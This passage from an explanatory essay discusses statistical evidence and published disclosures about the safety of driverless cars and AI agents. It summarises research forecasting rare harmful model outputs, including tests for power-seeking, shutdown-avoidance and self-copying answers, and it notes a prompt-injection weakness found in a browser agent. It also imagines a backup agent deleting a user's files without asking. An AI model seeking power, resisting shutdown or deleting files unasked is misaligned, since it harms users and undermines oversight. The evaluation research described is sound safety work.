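This is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies in all those miles, and it would show only that the cars are probably no worse than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet that is truly 20% better than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. A fleet that is 5% better would need 215 billion. More frequent outcomes take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that.

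The calculation treats every mile as equally risky and independent of the rest, but risk varies greatly from mile to mile, and one crash can kill several people. The comparison with human drivers is fair only if the cars drive the same mix of roads, and the national death rate covers every kind of road and includes motorcycles and lorries. Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that the human rate keeps changing. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a fleet that took decades to reach its target would be compared with an outdated rate.

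"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before release by test driving alone. Its arithmetic still holds, but in 2016 a fleet of 100 cars was larger than any then known. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

### What driverless fleets have shown since

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which is almost exactly the RAND distance. The distance alone does not complete the RAND test, which also requires that nobody died on the way. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not yet driven enough miles to publish a statistically meaningful comparison for deaths alone.

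The company does publish comparisons for more common outcomes. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

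Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and lets anyone download the data. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Its researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

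The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by US insurers, has reached similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. On this count, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

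The agreement on injuries makes it hard to dismiss the result as company publicity. But dividing the data quickly leaves small samples. IIHS counted only 64 driverless Waymo crashes of the kind people report, and its comparison ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Even over the full 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had only 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against about 13 expected for human drivers, a difference that could be due to chance.

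No comparable figures exist for other driverless fleets. US companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### What a fleet average leaves open

The owner of a self-driving car cannot assume that Waymo's record applies to it, because Waymo's cars run different software and can request help from a human agent in confusing situations. Tesla's own count of major collisions at least covers the system its customers use. But even a perfect crash rate for that exact model would not answer the owner's question about the tunnel.

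An overall failure rate limits the risk in a particular situation only if that situation arises more often than failures do. Let *r* be the overall failure rate and *f* the frequency of the situation, both per mile. Failures in that situation cannot outnumber all failures, so the chance that the car fails when the situation arises is at most *r*/*f*. Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. For a situation that arises ten times per million miles, the chance of an injury crash is therefore at most 6.7%. For one that arises once in ten million miles, *r*/*f* is 6.7, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The car could injure someone every time that situation arose and still have an overall rate of 0.67.

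The agent's user faces the same problem. Suppose the backup drive is full in one task out of 200. After 300 ordinary tasks without a failure, her upper limit on the overall failure rate is 1%, but she has probably seen a full drive only once or twice. To get a 1% limit for full drives, she needs about 300 tasks in which the drive is full. She could wait for these to occur over some 60,000 ordinary tasks, or she could stage the situation 300 times, which is far quicker but requires her to have thought of the right situation.

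### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Developers of language models can often learn more from each trial, because the output is partly random and some inputs come closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at the AI company Anthropic, uses this extra information to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

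Jones and colleagues measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will look safe in almost any single test, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion. In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers try to predict how high those probabilities will be.

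Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. Let *S(ψ)* be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of this share follows a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

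log *S(ψ)* = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then set *S(ψ)* to 1/*n* to find the score that one query in *n* would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

In an invented example, a developer estimates how likely each of 1,000 instructions is to make an agent delete files. One instruction in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the value shrank by a quarter when the rarity increased tenfold. The straight-line forecast assumes that it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 5.2 and then 3.9. This gives a probability of about 2% for the worst of 100,000 instructions. If the developer had run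 each of the 1,000 instructions once, the agent would probably not have deleted anything.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all designed to make a model explain how to produce it. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the results. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

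The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was still below two percentage points. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

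In most of these tests, the researchers also used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence as a substitute for the real danger. This takes little compute because a developer can calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities, but harmful instructions can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

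They also tried questions closer to the agent's situation. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a role as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no test instruction had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts for the worst instruction were off by an average of 14 percentage points. A model's choice between two written options may not match what an agent does with real files.

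The largest sets were at most a thousand times bigger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to deployments with billions of queries, but a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000, and they had no data on whether the line stays straight that far.

### Measuring rare outputs with an unsafe copy

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to get one. If a model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer at least once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers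 to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

Their method finds rare answers faster by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add it to the activity while the copy is writing. The copy produces harmful answers far more often, so its raw failure rate would be badly misleading. To correct for this, they weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

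estimate = (1/*k*) · Σ *h(xᵢ)* · *p(xᵢ)* / *q(xᵢ)*

Here *k* is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe copy, and *h(xᵢ)* is 1 if answer *xᵢ* is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of writing that answer is *p(xᵢ)* for the original model and *q(xᵢ)* for the unsafe copy. Suppose 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe copy to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If we instead sampled 500 answers from the original model and all were harmless, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6 in 1,000.

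Statisticians call this importance sampling, and its estimates are correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's behaviour into the copy. A harmful answer that the copy rarely writes could still be missing from a sample of 500, and the estimate would then be too low. In their experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

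The method also showed that the models are sensitive to wording. The researchers had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million, but its worst rewrite had a probability of 19%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have had no warning of this.

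Angell and colleagues tested whether the estimates carried over to unseen queries by randomly splitting 7,725 rewrites into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. Estimates from the evaluation set were good predictors of how likely the worst unseen query was to exceed various levels of harm. But all the rewrites came from 309 questions, so if the split was over individual rewrites, nearly every question appeared in both sets. The test therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar questions but provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The deployment set was also only about twice the size of the evaluation set, so the test did not assess forecasting at scale.

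An ordinary user cannot apply this method to a commercial agent, because it requires the model's weights. It also relies on a second model to classify which answers are harmful, and those classifications can be wrong. The experiments covered single answers from fairly small models, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before it deletes a file.

### When the future does not resemble the sample

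The rule of three, the fleet statistics and both methods for language models assume that future situations come from the same source as the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues state plainly that they did not study distribution shift. A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a fraction *w* of the agent's future tasks are of a kind that the user never sampled. If *ε* is her limit for the familiar tasks, the agent's overall failure rate could be as high as

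(1 − *w*)·*ε* + *w*

because nothing in her record prevents it from failing on every unfamiliar task. With 300 clean trials and 5% unfamiliar tasks, the limit rises from 1% to about 6%. If she had run 30,000 clean trials, it would still be about 5%. More trials of the old kind barely help, and she would do better to find out what the new tasks are and sample some of them.

Such shifts matter in driving. Among human drivers on the roads Waymo uses for comparison, injury crashes are more than three times as frequent per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate varies less, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, which is some evidence that its system copes with a change of city. But none of its present cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that its taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. No one can infer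 from this record how the cars would handle an icy mountain road.

The assumption fails most badly when somebody chooses the situation on purpose. An agent that reads its user's mail may handle thousands of ordinary messages safely, but a criminal who wants it to make a payment can keep rewriting his message until one version works, rather than sending one picked at random from the same kind of mail. The relevant probability is therefore the agent's chance of failing on the worst message, not its average chance across all messages.

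A software update has a similar effect even if the situations stay the same, because the old decision rule produced the earlier record. If the user has 300 clean tasks with the old version and 30 with the new one, the 30 alone give a limit of 9.5% for the new version. She could pool all 330 and claim 0.9%, but only by assuming that the update did not make the agent worse, which is what she wanted to find out. That assumption can be justified if a developer changes one line of a readable rule, because an engineer can work out which cases the change affects. It is harder to justify after a network is retrained, because retraining can alter its behaviour in any situation.

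Waymo pools all its software releases in its published crash rates. It argues that researchers have long done the same with other safety technology, and that splitting the miles by release would make the statistics too weak. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but the latest release has a much shorter record of its own. Waymo judges new releases by separate tests and a safety case before they go on the road. Kalra and Paddock had warned that verifying a change in performance statistically would take many millions of miles. Quartz put the fleet's total at over 220 million miles in March 2026, so it drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months to cover the RAND distance, and it would have to go that long without an update or a death.

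If a developer replaced an agent's model without telling the user after the 200th of her 300 failure-free tasks, only the last 100 are evidence about the current agent. Her upper limit on its failure rate is then 3% instead of 1%.

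## What developers publish about how their systems decide

A user who has no time to run hundreds of trials can still read what the developer has published. Car makers publish owner's manuals and descriptions of the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Developers of language models publish three main kinds of document. A model card briefly describes what a model is for and how well it did in tests. A system card reports more fully on what the developer tested a model or product for and how it behaved. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how the developer intends its model to behave and which principles take priority when they conflict.

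A learned policy has no readable rule to publish, so developers publish a mixture of aims, test results and descriptions of the controls around the model. If a specification requires a model to ask before doing anything irreversible, the agent's user knows what the developer wants to happen when the backup drive is full. She doesn't know that it will happen, because models do not always follow their specifications. A system card might include how often the model asked in tests, which is stronger evidence, but only for situations like those tested.

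### What a car manual answers

Mercedes-Benz's documents for DRIVE PILOT, its Level 3 system, are unusually specific and show how much a manual can tell an owner. In June 2023, Mercedes-Benz became the first company allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in California (California DMV, 2023). The company may soon drop the system from some models.

Developers are clearest about the operating domain. On its US website, Mercedes-Benz lists the main conditions for using its automated driving system: an approved freeway with clear lane markings, moderate to heavy traffic moving at under 40 miles per hour, daylight, clear weather, no construction zone, and a driver visible to the car's camera. The complete list is in the owner's manual. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz first offered the system on 13,191 kilometres of motorway. An owner can check most of these conditions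 from the driver's seat, although "clear weather" and "moderate traffic" are somewhat open to interpretation.

The 2024 Mercedes-Benz S-Class manual also describes what DRIVE PILOT does in a few situations. If another vehicle swerves in close, the system slows down or takes evasive action within its lane. In a traffic jam, it can move towards the edge of the lane to help form an emergency corridor, the gap that drivers leave for ambulances. These statements nearly give the value of *π(s)*, but "slows down or takes evasive action" leaves two possible actions, and "swerves in close" covers many distances and speeds.

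The manual is more useful on what the system cannot do. DRIVE PILOT cannot change lanes by itself or overtake, which rules out those responses in every situation, including those nobody thought to describe. The owner has to trust the company on this, but a manufacturer can know that its car has no lane-changing function much more easily than it can know how a learned policy will behave in every emergency.

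None of these statements gives the owner a failure rate. A printed manual also cannot show which software the car is running, because the manual does not change when the maker installs an update.

A manual also sets out the owner's duties, sometimes more precisely than the car's behaviour. The driver of an S-Class becomes responsible for controlling it again as soon as he steers, accelerates or brakes. Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement*, a separate booklet for US cars, warns that the warranty does not cover damage to the car caused by ignoring the instructions. An owner who reads the manual carefully will know when he is responsible for a crash, even if he can't tell how the car would have tried to avoid it.

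### What the developers of agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is the most systematic survey of public documents about software agents. It covers the information publicly available about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers selected these from 95 candidates. Each product had to be open to the public, able to carry out general tasks with little supervision, and usable without software engineering to set it up. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. The 30 agents include 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

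Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, including who makes it, which model it uses, when it asks for approval and who has tested it. At least one other author reviewed each entry. The developers then had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded, and only four developers made substantive comments.

The authors opened accounts and explored the interfaces where they could, but they did not test how any agent behaved. An entry about payment approval therefore records what the company has disclosed, and the authors did not check whether the agent asks for approval. A blank entry means that they found no public information. The company may have run careful tests without publishing the results.

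Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. No public information was found for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries. The share of safety entries without information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

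For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 the authors found no information about testing by third parties. Nine of the agents came with published scores for how well they perform tasks, so companies were readier to report what their agents can do than what goes wrong. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Elsewhere in the paper, the authors count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.)

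The Index also covers users' controls while an agent is working. The categories in the table come from different fields and do not add up to 30.

| Control | What the public documents describe | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Approval | Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying | 4 |
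| Live oversight | A "watch mode" in which the user follows critical actions as they happen | 5 |
| Action traces | A detailed record of actions, with the agent's written reasoning | 10 |
| Action traces | A summary of the reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| Usage monitoring | None, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| Stopping | A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
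| Stopping | No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |

These differences matter to the user with the full backup drive. An agent that asks before editing files ought to ask before deleting them. One that asks only about logins and payments ought to check with her before buying storage, but it could delete files from an online account without asking. A trace would show her the deletion only afterwards. A stop button helps only if she is watching, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from service. Of these controls, only approval can protect her files if the drive fills up while she is asleep.

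### ChatGPT Agent and Comet

Staufer and colleagues compare two products that can act on websites for their users. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with a browser and a command terminal that has limited network access. It asks for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as completing a purchase. OpenAI's system card reports tests of whether the agent follows the company's usage policies, treats people fairly, makes things up, or gives in to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The card also covers tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons.

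This gives the user partial answers to all four of the things she may want to establish:

- Named situation: if the agent can finish the backup only by buying storage, it should stop at the checkout and ask.
- Forbidden actions: an agent confined to a hosted computer cannot delete files from a drive in her home, unless she gives it another route to them. It can still reach any online storage that she logs it into, and "sensitive operations" may or may not include deletion.
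- Failure rate: the test results are relevant, but they cover the questions and attacks that OpenAI chose, in proportions that may be nothing like her own tasks.
- The system now running: ChatGPT Agent adds a digital signature to every request it sends to a website, which the site can check against a public key. No other agent in the Index does this. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't prove that the model behind it is the one OpenAI tested.

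Perplexity gives users much less information about its browser, Comet. The AI Agent Index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes. It places ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Comet at levels 4 to 5. Once given a task, Comet works by itself, and the user cannot easily intervene until it finishes. The Index's online entry for Comet lists no safety evaluations, third-party tests or performance benchmarks, though it records a scheme for reporting security flaws. Perplexity has also published research on defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent treats them as commands. Even so, Brave, a rival browser company, found Comet vulnerable to this kind of attack.

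The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls Comet one of the most high-risk and least transparent browser agents in the Index. Comet's lack of transparency is well documented, but these documents can't show whether it behaves better or worse than ChatGPT. ChatGPT is also among the eight products for which the Index lists known incidents or security concerns, and a company that publishes nothing could still have built a careful agent. A Comet user has almost no published claims to check. Either company may have disclosed more since the end of 2025.

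### When the document describes only the model

Most agent developers don't make the model their product depends on. Developers in the Index, apart from the largest AI companies and the Chinese developers, rely mainly on GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A user who looks for safety information about such an agent may find a system card for the underlying model, which another company wrote before the agent existed.

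Suppose a model's system card reports that, in test conversations, the model nearly always recommended asking before deleting files. A software company then uses the model to build a backup agent. It adds a tool that deletes files permanently and a standing instruction to finish jobs without bothering the user. The agent's memory includes one user's remark from last spring that she was tired of questions about old files. The agent also connects to a storage service that wrongly labels some of her files as duplicates. When her drive is full, the agent deletes those files. Every result in the system card may still be correct, because nobody tested the model with this tool, instruction, memory and storage service.

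The decision rule *π* that the user cares about belongs to the whole product. Testers who examine a model by itself learn how one part behaves in their test environment. Staufer and colleagues also argue that safety-critical behaviour emerges from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's abilities. They warn that documents about the model could give regulators and buyers false assurance about the agent.

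Two customers of the same company can have agents with different decision rules. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, lets business customers build agents on its Breeze platform by filling in templates. The platform automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. Actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts in response to an event can run without approval. Customers have no way to inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee everything they will build. On nine of the business platforms in the Index, customers can choose between models from several providers, so the old model's system card may no longer apply after a customer switches. Twenty of the 30 agents also support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting outside tools to a model, so users may add tools that the agent's developer has never tested.

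OpenAI is in a better position with ChatGPT Agent because it controls both the model and the software around it and can test them together, but it has little control over the websites the agent visits or the outside tools it uses. The same chat window also handles both simple questions and autonomous actions on the web, so users may not realise that a request has moved from one to the other. The gap between model and product is a smaller problem for car manuals, because the maker sells the sensors, software and brakes together and describes the assembled car.

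### The duty to inform in the EU AI Act

Developers wrote most of these documents voluntarily. In the European Union, the AI Act will make some information compulsory for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider, which is usually the developer, must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must contain at least:

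- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where relevant, its performance for particular groups of people, details of its data, and information that helps to explain or interpret its output;
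- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it was first assessed;
- the measures for human oversight;
- the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

This is much more than most agent developers in the Index published about safety. The accuracy figures would help a reader judge the failure rate, and the planned changes and updates would help somewhat in identifying which system is running. The information is less helpful for named situations, because a provider must list the circumstances in which its system may become dangerous, but the article doesn't explicitly require it to state what the system will do in them. The list also has no separate item for actions the system can never take, although a provider might describe such limits in the item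 on human oversight.

Article 13 is written for "deployers", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. An employer who uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants is a deployer and must get the instructions. The definition excludes a woman who uses an agent to back up her family videos, and her agent is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway. A private buyer can read any instructions that come with a product, but the legal test is whether deployers can understand them.

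Article 13 does not help the car's owner either. The 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few provisions to products in one part of the Act's first annex, and Article 13 is not among them. That part includes motor vehicles, as the copy of the annex on the Institute's website shows. Separate vehicle-approval rules govern cars.

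Even deployers will have to wait, because the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems when it entered into force, six days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as those covered by the safety laws in the other part of the annex. The lawmakers explained in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that delays to technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

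### The case for fuller disclosure, and its costs

One reason for fuller disclosure is that, in Millar's view, owners should have a say in what their car does in the tunnel case, and they need information before they buy it to have that say. A more practical reason is that outsiders can test a published claim if it is definite. If a company states that its agent always asks before deleting anything, a customer can disprove this with a log of one unapproved deletion. Without the statement, the log would be evidence of only a single incident. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting looks insufficient and that governments may need to require a standard set of disclosures.

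Critics can reply that nobody will read the result. Article 13 requires instructions that are both concise and complete, and these aims conflict for an agent that can attempt almost any task. Completed entries in the Index average 14 words, or roughly 500 words per agent, which suggests that a useful summary need not be long. But a line as short as "The agent asks before sensitive operations" doesn't tell the user with the full drive what counts as sensitive. A short page for users with a long report behind it would help if readers understand the short page, which researchers have to test separately.

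Companies also have secrets to protect, including their models' weights, training data and standing instructions. Users mostly don't need these to know what a system will do, though secrecy is a fair objection where they do. Mercedes-Benz, for example, can reveal that its car never changes lanes, and this wouldn't help a competitor build one. Detailed test results are harder to publish because they may show rivals where a product is weak. Companies could instead disclose them confidentially to a regulator, and the 2026 amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to explain their systems. Confidential disclosure may protect users, but it doesn't tell them how a system will behave.

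Some disclosures would help criminals, but keeping a rule secret when anyone can find it by experiment harms honest users more than it hinders attackers. If a developer announced that its agent pays invoices below €20 without asking, a fraudster would send invoices for €19. But the fraudster could also buy the agent and discover the threshold in an afternoon, whereas an ordinary customer might never think to look. Secrecy is easier to justify for the exact wording of a successful attack, which a developer can withhold while still reporting how often such attacks work.

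False reassurance is the most serious of these problems, because longer documents can make it worse. HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had tested Breeze for security weaknesses, but it did not give the methods or results. A long system card can also mislead if it reports tests on bomb-making when the user is concerned about a full backup drive. Staufer and colleagues describe the pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles and disclose the evidence selectively.

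More specific documentation might solve this problem, though longer documentation would not. Suppose the backup agent's developer published this statement: "In 1,000 simulated tasks with a full drive, version 4.2 asked the user 970 times, bought storage 27 times and deleted files 3 times. We did not test it with the user away." It gives the situation, the version and the rate of each action without revealing trade secrets. The user would also learn that nobody has tested what the agent will do after she goes to bed. She would still have to trust the developer's count, or fill her spare drive and run the tests herself.

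## What tests of edge cases reveal

Car owners cannot safely test how their cars respond to a child in the road, but a motoring club can run the test with a dummy. Tests like this create edge cases deliberately, so testers don't have to wait for them to occur over millions of miles of driving. The tester chooses a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out at night, and which conditions to vary, such as the pedestrian's size and clothing. She also decides in advance what counts as a failure and repeats each run if possible, because one success may be luck.

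### How a condition escapes the test

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of emergency braking in six cars. According to Fakti.bg's article *ADAC*, the testers first found, for each car, a speed at which it could still avoid hitting a dummy without high-visibility clothing. They then based the other runs on that speed and changed what the dummy wore.

| Dummy | Result at night |
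|---|---|
| Adult in a simple high-visibility vest | All six cars braked in time |
| Adult in standard reflective workwear | Almost all reacted too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothes | All six cars detected the child |
| Child in reflective clothes with a school bag | Only the Mercedes CLA detected the child |

Emergency braking systems can miss children in reflective clothing, according to dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. Few people would have predicted this, because reflective clothing makes a child easier for a human driver to see, and a tester looking for a hard case would naturally dress the dummy in black. An ADAC spokesman quoted in the article said the club's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems. ADAC thinks the fault lies mostly in the software that classifies road users. It still tells parents to dress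 their children in reflective clothing, because the benefit with human drivers outweighs the risk.

Neither the law nor the official rating schemes require cars to recognise pedestrians in reflective clothing, so a car can pass every compulsory test and still fail to recognise them. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, announced that the 2026 Tesla Model Y had passed its new tests, which include emergency braking for pedestrians. A Model Y was also among the five cars that failed to detect the child in reflective clothing in ADAC's test. The two cars may have run different software, but the same software could also produce both results.

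Testers can also miss a combination of conditions even when each condition is on their list. With ten conditions and four settings for each, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. At ten minutes per run, a test track running day and night would need 20 years to try each of them once. Testers often choose runs so that every *pair* of settings occurs together at least once, which takes only a few dozen runs. But the failure ADAC found involved at least two conditions, a child and reflective clothing, and possibly a third, darkness. If it needs all three, a test that covered only pairs might have put the child in reflective clothing in daylight and missed the failure.

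Such designs don't help with a condition that nobody listed. Testers usually hold those conditions constant so that they can compare cars tested on different days. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), from the car-safety rating programme for south-east Asia, requires weather without rain, snow or blowing dust except in specified scenarios. It also limits how quickly a test curve may tighten. A car's score in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a sharper bend in fog.

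The scoring can hide failures too. Under ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026), when a car encounters the same condition several times on public roads, testers score each occasion, discard the lowest 10% of the scores (at least one), and average the rest. This stops a single fluke from lowering a car's rating, but it can also discard the rare failure an owner is worried about. A car that merges perfectly nine times and dangerously once would get a perfect score for merging, unless the dangerous merge also incurred one of the protocol's separate penalties.

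### Thirty-six cars on a closed motorway

The largest independent comparison of this kind may be the one that Dongchedi, a Chinese car website, released in July 2025. It closed a real motorway and tested 36 models with their driver-assistance systems switched on, all of them Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six motorway scenarios:

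- the car in front darts into another lane and reveals a stopped car;
- temporary roadworks block the lane at short notice;
- at night, roadworks force a merge beside a truck that juts into the lane;
- an unlit car stands across two lanes at night, as if after a crash;
- a car joins from a slip road and cuts aggressively across the lanes;
- a boar runs across the road.

Dongchedi also staged nine city scenarios with mannequins and mock vehicles. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives the number of runs and the number of passes, and the difference is the number of failures.

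| Setting | Cars | Scenarios | Runs | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 36 | 6 | 183 | 44 (24%) | 139 |
| City | 26 | 9 | 233 | 103 (44%) | 130 |

No car passed every scenario in Dongchedi's driver-assistance test. Luo (2025) reports in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* that 58% of the cars stopped safely when a child ran into the road. The figure of 216 crashes in Electrek's headline is 36 cars times six scenarios, not a count of crashes. Pass rates are not directly comparable across scenarios, because some cars were too damaged to continue and Dongchedi put only the best car of each brand through some of the harder scenarios.

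Each car had only one attempt at each scenario, which is a bigger weakness. By the formula for a run without failures, a single pass is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95% in that scenario. Repetition would probably have changed some results. Electrek describes Tesla's Model 3 and Model X as having the same system, and each passed five of the six motorway scenarios, but the Model X drove into the roadworks and the Model 3 hit the boar. Aito's most advanced model, the M9, failed the scenario with the truck at night, which the cheaper M7 passed.

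Conflicting test results might be due to different software versions or to chance. If a car avoids a hazard 80% of the time, two independent runs will have different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A buyer who saw only one of those runs would learn little about how often the car avoids the hazard.

The videos are more useful to an owner than the pass marks. Many cars swerved before they braked, even when another vehicle occupied the next lane, then returned to their own lane too late to stop. An owner who has seen his own model do this has some evidence about how it might respond to an obstacle at the mouth of a tunnel, but the evidence is weak because the motorway in the videos had a second lane to swerve into and the tunnel has only a wall.

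Most of the published objections came from bloggers and other critics, not the manufacturers. They complained that speeds and following distances varied between cars, that some scenarios were unrealistically extreme, and that somebody might have interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardised conditions, and that the results showed how the systems performed in those scenarios, not their overall ability. Huawei's car alliance, whose models did less well than its advertising might suggest, declined to comment. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) notes that NIO, XPeng and Li Auto had not responded publicly by then. China's state broadcaster first shared the footage as a joint project, then edited its post to remove its own name.
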